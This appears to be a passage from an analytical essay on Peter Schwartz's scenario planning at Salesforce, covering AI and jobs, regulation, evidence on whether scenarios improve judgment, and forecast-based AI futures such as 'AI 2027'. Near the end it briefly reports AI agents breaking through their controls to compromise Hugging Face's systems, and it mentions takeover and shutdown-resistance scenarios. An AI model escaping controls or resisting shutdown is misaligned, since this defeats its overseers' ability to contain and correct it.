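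Schwartz and his team expect criminals and hostile states to use AGI for autonomous weapons, surveillance, cyberattacks and disinformation, and they list runaway AI among legitimate concerns. They want systems that are competent at their tasks and hard to hijack, laws that settle who is liable for mistakes, human oversight and global cooperation. These safeguards deal mainly with misuse and accidents. For a system that pursues its own goals, they offer only a general hope of aligning AGI with human values. They also describe the ideal amount of human supervision as none, and they don't explain how to reconcile this with their call for oversight.

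### Bank typists and dystopian films

Schwartz gave his clearest view on jobs in Ipsos' *How AI can reduce the friction in work and life*. The interview is undated, but he mentions that Apple had just introduced its headset, which suggests 2023 or early 2024. In the 1950s, he says, the back room of a bank was full of women typing statements. Mainframe computers eliminated those jobs, and "We don't miss them for a moment." The banks grew and hired some of the women as tellers, a few became executives, and others found work in an expanding service economy. He expects the same from AI and doubts that it will take many jobs. "I think that the fear there is exaggerated," he says.

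The story is better evidence about the economy than about what happened to the typists. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied a similar case, in which automatic switchboards replaced American telephone operators between the 1920s and 1940s. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards found other work, as Schwartz would predict. But the operators who lost their jobs were more likely than similar women to be out of work or in worse-paid work ten years later. Schwartz's forecast is also hard to reconcile with the AGI essay, in which he and Savarese expect AI to help with or replace every routine mental task.

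In 2025, Schwartz discussed AI's effect on jobs on Inside CVC's podcast *AI, Uncertainty, and the Future of Work*. The host said that AI was doing 30 to 50 per cent of Salesforce's work, a figure from Benioff. Schwartz corrected him, saying that the figure applied only to certain functions and that AI replaces tasks more than whole jobs. He said that human taste, judgment, trust and creativity will create new work, and imagined "trust accountants" who would audit the data and behaviour of AI systems.

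His argument about taste is the weakest of these. He said that an AI could call his wife's painting a good picture of an orchid but not beautiful, because it doesn't know what beauty means. He may be right, but clients pay illustrators for pictures, and many will accept a good one from a machine that doesn't understand beauty. The argument about trust is stronger, since people may want somebody they can hold responsible.

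The team set out its own view on 26 August 2025 in Salesforce's *In the Agentic Era, Human Imagination Must Shape the Jobs of Tomorrow* (2025), which quotes Costigan but not Schwartz. It starts with a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The team blames such fears partly on an "imagination warp", the influence of films like *The Terminator*. According to Jay Ogilvy, Schwartz's co-founder at GBN, whom the piece also quotes, people writing a negative scenario need only "take reality as we know it and kick it to pieces".

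A fear can be justified wherever it comes from, and Amodei was talking about what his company's models can do. Schwartz's own work also counts against the complaint about films. He consulted on *WarGames*, which told a frightening story about a machine and led President Reagan to ask a useful question.

The team's economic arguments are better:

- Some services are short of workers, so an agent that ends a three-hour telephone queue may not displace anyone.
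- Cheaper work can create more demand for it, as spreadsheets did for financial analysis.
- About 60 per cent of the jobs Americans held in 2018 did not exist in 1940, according to a study led by the economist David Autor.

The team concedes that retraining often failed factory workers in the late twentieth century, but expects it to be easier for office workers, because their new jobs will resemble their old ones and AI can coach them. The team is less candid about productivity. It cites an experiment in which programmers finished a task 55.8 per cent faster with AI, then describes as "more mixed" a 2025 study by the research group METR, which found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI.

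The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

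Schwartz has so far been right about the total number of jobs. But some professions seem to be getting harder to enter, which his bank story leaves out because the typists already had jobs when the computers came. Other executives expect worse. Stoller's *AI disruption arrived 6 years early* (June 2026) reported on data showing that no job was immune to disruption. In Fortune's *Workday CEO Aneel Bhusri* (October 2026), the head of a rival software company expects AI to displace "a lot" of jobs within five years.

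Salesforce's own staffing is an awkward test of what the team says about AI and jobs. The team's August 2025 article quotes Benioff saying that AI and people will work together, with no "wholesale replacement of human beings". About a week later he said on a podcast that Salesforce had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were doing more of the work. The company said it had moved hundreds of those workers to other roles. The reduction is about 5 per cent of a workforce of some 75,000, so it is hardly wholesale, but it is a large loss in customer support, where Schwartz expected agents to succeed first.

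### Are extinction stories only warnings?

Ipsos asked Schwartz whether it helps for AI developers to warn about their own technology. He said that a pessimistic scenario about a business is a planning tool, while stories about the end of humanity are "warnings and play a very different kind of function." He still saw value in warnings, crediting Herman Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* with making people think seriously about nuclear war and helping to bring about arms control.

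The distinction makes sense for most of his clients, but whether a story is a warning or a planning scenario depends on what its reader controls. A bank that adds human extinction to its set of scenarios learns nothing about where to open branches, because every option does equally badly. For a government deciding whether to license the training of a powerful model, an extinction scenario could be the most important in the set, because the government's choice might change the chance of the disaster.

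Kahn is also an odd example for Schwartz's purpose. The planning scenarios in that book were grim. Kahn compared wars that killed from 2 million to 160 million Americans and estimated how long the country would need to recover from each, because he thought civil defence and military strategy could determine which of these outcomes occurred.

Schwartz's two categories, a bad business outcome and the end of humanity, leave out everything in between. His own climate report for the Pentagon, written with Randall, described famine, mass migration and war, which people survive. It therefore doesn't contradict what he said about extinction, but it does show that a warning about disaster can include practical recommendations, in this case better climate models and rehearsed responses to food shortages. Many of people's worries about AI are also about disasters short of extinction, such as an engineered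 pandemic or a system that its owners cannot shut down for a week.

### Falsehood and regulation

Schwartz told Ipsos that his biggest worry was deliberate falsification, as distinct from AI models' accidental mistakes. On the 2025 podcast, he said fake information is very easy to produce and very hard to control. He would judge it by the harm intended. A fake picture of his fellow guest, the AI entrepreneur Richard Socher, making an impossible basketball shot is harmless, but one of Socher beating his wife could ruin him.

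Schwartz told Inside CVC that he wants developers to disclose how they trained a system, what kind of algorithms it uses and what it is for. He also wants rules for applications with large consequences. He opposes regulating the inner mechanisms of AI, because they are "just too complicated" and regulators could make big mistakes. Socher made the podcast's harsher remarks about existential risk, including a complaint that talk of it has demoralised Europe.

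Rules for particular uses work well when a product has one use, such as software that reads X-rays, which a regulator can test by checking its readings against the X-rays. These rules work less well for a general model that millions of people use for purposes its developer never planned, or for dangers that arise in a laboratory before there is a product to regulate. Disclosure would help in those cases, but only if someone outside the company can check it, which requires some of the technical inspection Schwartz wants to avoid. His position is also closer to European law than he suggests. The European Union's AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on high-risk uses and requires transparency from model developers, yet he said on the same podcast that European regulation was already holding companies back.

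### What Salesforce stands to gain

Salesforce's commercial interest is plain in the magazine. The team says its 2024 futures concern personal AI, not the tools Salesforce builds, but one character's favourite helpers include Einstein, Salesforce's own AI assistant. The third issue, *Inventing with AI Agents* (2024), followed the launch of Agentforce and drew on Salesforce's annual conference. The web version of the August 2025 jobs article has an advertisement for Agentforce in the middle. Two days after that article, Benioff (2025) announced "the most significant transformation of work in history" in *What the Agentic AI Era Means for Business*. Forrester, an independent analyst firm, complains in *Salesforce Dreams Of The Agentic Enterprise* that the company used the phrase "agentic enterprise" without defining it.

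Salesforce's interest is more specific than wanting to sell AI. It loses money if agents disappoint, but because it has traditionally charged for each employee who uses its software, it may also lose money if agents replace too many of its customers' staff. Some investors fear that AI will destroy such companies, an idea that Benioff rejected in September 2026, according to *‘It’s going to make software so much better’* (Kelly, 2026). Salesforce would profit most from a future in which large numbers of people and agents work side by side, which is also the future the team recommends.

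Salesforce's commercial interest in the forecast does not make it wrong. Workday also sells business software and is rebuilding itself around agents, yet its chief executive predicts heavy job losses, so that interest does not dictate the forecast. Schwartz had been optimistic about technology for decades before he joined Salesforce, and he publicly narrowed Benioff's claim about how much work AI does. He is less willing to challenge Benioff's decisions, at least in public. He told Inside CVC that he works directly for Benioff, loves him and would otherwise have retired. When the host asked what people who lead innovation should stop doing, Schwartz chose to answer about Benioff and could not think of anything Benioff should stop.

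## What studies show about scenarios as a guide to AI

Schwartz's employer may have influenced his opinions about AI, but his method could still help people who disagree with him. Researchers have done surprisingly little to test whether it does. By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning. More than 30 years later, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) described a search for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment. The search found three, all with students.

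### Tetlock's exercise on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts about politics and economics for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He found that "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and change their minds more readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

Tetlock then gave some of the experts a scenario exercise about the Japanese economy and the possible break-up of Canada. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes in Canada added up to 100 per cent, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. He next split those outcomes into detailed stories that combined separatist election wins, referendum results, recessions and degrees of bitterness. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the average expert's probabilities for these stories added up to 158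 per cent, and the foxes' to 209 per cent.

For example, a manager might estimate the chance that the company's AI agents will cause a serious loss next year, then imagine several stories of how the year might go. A cause counts only if it produces the year's first serious loss, so no two stories can both happen.

| | First estimate | After imagining the details | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
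| **Serious loss** | 20% | 40% (hackers 15, a mistaken payment 15, leaked data 10) | 32% |
| **No serious loss** | 80% | 85% (agents work well 45, staff barely use them 40) | 68% |
| **Total** | 100% | 125% | 100% |

The manager's estimate of the risk has risen from 20 to 32 per cent without any new information about the agents. Each story seems possible while the manager is thinking about it, and keeping all the others in mind is tiring. Scaling the numbers back so that they add up doesn't restore the original estimate. When Tetlock's experts worked through scenarios, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. In *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that foxes who specialised in the topic suffered most, and concludes that scenario consultants are too confident in their method for curing overconfidence.

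The impossible probability totals are a mistake whatever happened to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence. It comes from only two topics, and Quebec voted to stay in Canada in 1995 by about one percentage point, so an expert who had raised the chance of a break-up was not far wrong. Schwartz could reply that he never asks for probabilities, but managers who read scenarios still form a sense of how likely each one is, and Tetlock's result suggests that vivid stories inflate it.

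Training may help forecasters overcome their biases. In a later forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, some volunteers took a short course in scenario development. It taught them to look for drivers, to consider best and worst cases, and to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Others learned probabilistic reasoning. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says there is little evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, but calls this training a rare exception. This is encouraging for scenarios combined with probabilities, which Schwartz's method leaves out.

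### Evidence from students and freight executives

The management scholar Paul Schoemaker had reported better results in 1993. He asked MBA students to estimate figures such as a company's market share or profit margin, with a range for each. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges. This is usually an improvement, since people tend to make such ranges too narrow. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened them simply because he asked twice.

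Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group in 1996, and they found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate up to five decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than students who had read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree because of their designs, or because the MBA students knew more about their topics. If familiarity is the reason, it is worrying for AI scenarios, because most executives know much less about AI in 2046 than about their own profit margins, and probably no more than the undergraduates knew about their topics.

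Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts appear as gains or losses. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just finished an absorbing exercise may well feel good about what they decided.

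The freight study by Phadnis and colleagues is more realistic. They held workshops at American transport agencies, using scenarios built on two axes, like Schwartz's. The participants included government planners and chief executives of freight carriers, and the agencies intended to use their advice. Each expert first judged whether the agency should invest in projects such as highways, rail lines and ports, looking 30 years ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of employers similar across groups. The groups discussed their own scenarios in the morning and compared results in the afternoon.

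Experts at a state transport department changed 55 per cent of their 343 judgments, counting changes in either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Experts at a port changed 69 per cent of 285. Yet overall confidence barely moved, and at the port it averaged 0.81 both before and after the experts used the scenarios. They became more favourable to investments that were useful in the scenario they had worked on, and less favourable to those that were wasteful in it. After seeing all the scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of investing. The hospital that gives its AI agents authority one task at a time keeps similar flexibility.

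These workshops had no control group either, and some experts would have changed their answers anyway. But the scenarios' influence is hard to dismiss, because the researchers assigned them at random and similar experts moved in different directions after reading different ones. The result is encouraging for teams that compare several scenarios, but less so for readers who see only one, since even a randomly chosen scenario changed experts' minds.

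A newer experiment tested whether scenarios help people abandon a strategy that has stopped working. In Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024), players competed in a business simulation that they could win only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when the old strategy had been very successful. That is discouraging for established software companies facing AI, because they have the most to unlearn. The game was also designed to reward switching, while a real company can lose a great deal by adopting a new technology too early.

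None of these studies concerned AI, and none followed real decisions long enough to learn how they turned out. The freight experts most resemble Schwartz's clients, but a port has decades to adjust, while an AI product can be out of date within a year. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, tested only a single use of the method. Teams that return to their scenarios for years and watch their signposts might do better, but nobody has run that trial. For AI strategy, the experiments support the modest claim that comparing scenarios can change minds and make people value flexibility, but they don't show that it makes anyone's picture of AI more accurate.

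### Probabilities, axes and speed

Critics of using Schwartz's method for AI complain most that its scenarios have no probabilities. A government may have money for only one large programme, either to defend hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks or to prevent companies from losing control of powerful models. Scenarios can show that both dangers are plausible, but an official who chooses one programme is still ranking the dangers. Without probabilities, nobody can score the scenarios afterwards to learn whose judgment to trust next time.

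In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire defends plausibility with the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed that people rate outcomes by how much each would surprise them. Several rival outcomes can all be unsurprising, and the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so Tetlock's impossible totals could not arise. The theory also draws attention to extreme outcomes, which an average would hide.

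The available probability estimates are a poor basis for ranking AI's worst dangers. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's estimate. Still, an official can't use surprise ratings to decide how to divide a budget. Rough probability ranges would at least show whether the decision depends on which group is right.

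A scenario matrix also leaves out most of what could matter. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) uses the pace of AI progress and workers' readiness for it as its two axes. In the future called Stalled Progress, AI improves steadily but workers lack the skills to use it, so the gains go to a few companies and regions while skilled trades become more valuable. This scenario is useful to an employer planning its training budget, but neither axis covers whether AI systems stay under human control or whether countries fight over AI chips. Adding every such question would make the matrix unworkable, since ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 combinations.

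Schwartz's defenders can reply that the axes only separate the stories, and that the writers should work the other forces into each one. A team can also add a fifth scenario for an extreme event. O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* defends the simple grid by arguing that only time will settle whether AI causes mass unemployment, and that a company needs a strategy that improves its odds either way. The grid works for one company with one decision, but it works badly for a regulator who needs a list of dangers, because a disaster that fits neither axis is easy to forget.

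The third complaint is that AI changes faster than planners can write scenarios. British officials developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* has since updated the work because AI's abilities, investment in AI and world politics had changed so much. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a streamlined process that uses AI to save time. Working faster weakens the scenarios if teams do it by cutting their research into driving forces.

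Parts of a scenario can remain useful after others become outdated, however. One scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* assumes that private investors stop funding enormous training facilities, but spending kept growing through 2026. Only the scenario's dates need changing, because a company that depends on cheap AI should still ask what it would do if investors pulled out.

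### Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argue that planners should combine scenarios with forecasts. In a forecasting tournament, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30 per cent better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But their accuracy falls towards that of guessing when they forecast three to five years ahead, and they can answer only narrow questions. Scenarios cover the distant future and broad questions, but don't show which future is becoming more likely.

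Their solution is to write a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario and have skilled forecasters put probabilities on the answers. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means somebody who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI agents transform hospitals?" fails this test, while "Will an American insurer cut premiums for wards where agents act alone by the end of 2028?" comes much closer, though a strict clairvoyant would still need to know how large a cut counts.

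A good question also has different likely answers in different scenarios. Suppose managers give a 20 per cent chance to a future in which agents do most office work by 2030. They think an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening by 2028 in that future and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. If the event happens, the chance of that future rises to 50 per cent, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. An event equally likely in every scenario would leave the estimate at 20 per cent. This calculation needs a starting probability for the scenario, which Schwartz would refuse to give. Scoblic and Tetlock ask for probabilities only on the short-term questions and watch whether the answers move in the same direction.

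Scoblic and Tetlock's own example shows how hard it is to choose the questions. They took Triumphant China, one of four futures for China in 2050 that RAND, an American research institute, had written. They asked whether China would control a disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. The answer to the first two was no, but few people had expected growth close to 10 per cent, so they learned little from that answer. The third question has become misleading because the American government put most of Voice of America's staff on leave in 2025, and China's network could now overtake Voice of America without China becoming any stronger. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend varied questions for this reason, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one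 bad question.

Long-range forecasting works better for some subjects than for others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. They deliberately chose matters that change slowly, so the result is a poor guide to AI.

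RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman break each scenario into drivers and observable signals, then write questions about the signals, choosing questions whose answers would be most useful for a decision. The team revises the scenarios when an answer surprises them. One trial topic was how AI will change now that companies ship agents as desktop products. The procedure partly addresses the complaint about speed, since the team can replace a few questions without rewriting every scenario.

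### Four futures or one dated story

Most people who write about AI's future still offer either several scenarios or a single story. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) takes the first approach. Scott Snyder, a senior fellow at the Wharton business school, wrote it for business leaders in November, after six months of news that pointed in different directions. In one incident, AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such mixed signals give leaders good reason to prepare for more than one future, but four scenarios taken together are as hard to prove wrong as Schwartz's scenarios for the Soviet Union were.

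Scenarios are easier to check when they include numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change in the American economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. These outcomes differ enough to show up in ordinary government statistics, though perhaps not until it is too late to prepare.

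"AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, tells one story month by month. An invented company called OpenBrain builds AI that surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes far more capable than people in every field by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the companies race on and AI wipes out humanity by 2030, and in the other they slow down and people keep control. Schwartz would probably call the first ending a warning, but because the story gives dates, readers can compare the events leading up to that ending with what happens. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for these events, but that they could easily take longer.

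They have also corrected themselves publicly, which Schwartz and Leyden rarely did with "The Long Boom". In late 2025 they published a new model, in which coding is fully automated about three years later than in their previous one. Early in 2026 they graded their story's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. That spring they moved their dates partway back towards the original ones.

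The best public signpost for "AI 2027" is a measure from METR of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks are in software. In March 2025 the best models managed about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, models will reach about 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work, in March 2027 and a full working year in the autumn of 2028. "AI 2027" therefore looks early by a year or more, unless progress speeds up sharply, but it still looks much better than a forecast that AI would stall.

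The same measure can rule out at most two of the World Economic Forum's four futures, because it tracks how fast AI is progressing but not whether workers are ready. It is also a weak guide to when a hospital should trust an agent, since a system that fails half the time is useless on a ward. Some of the most important claims in "AI 2027" are about how much AI speeds up research inside the company that builds it, which outsiders can check only if AI companies publish the figures or give independent evaluators access.
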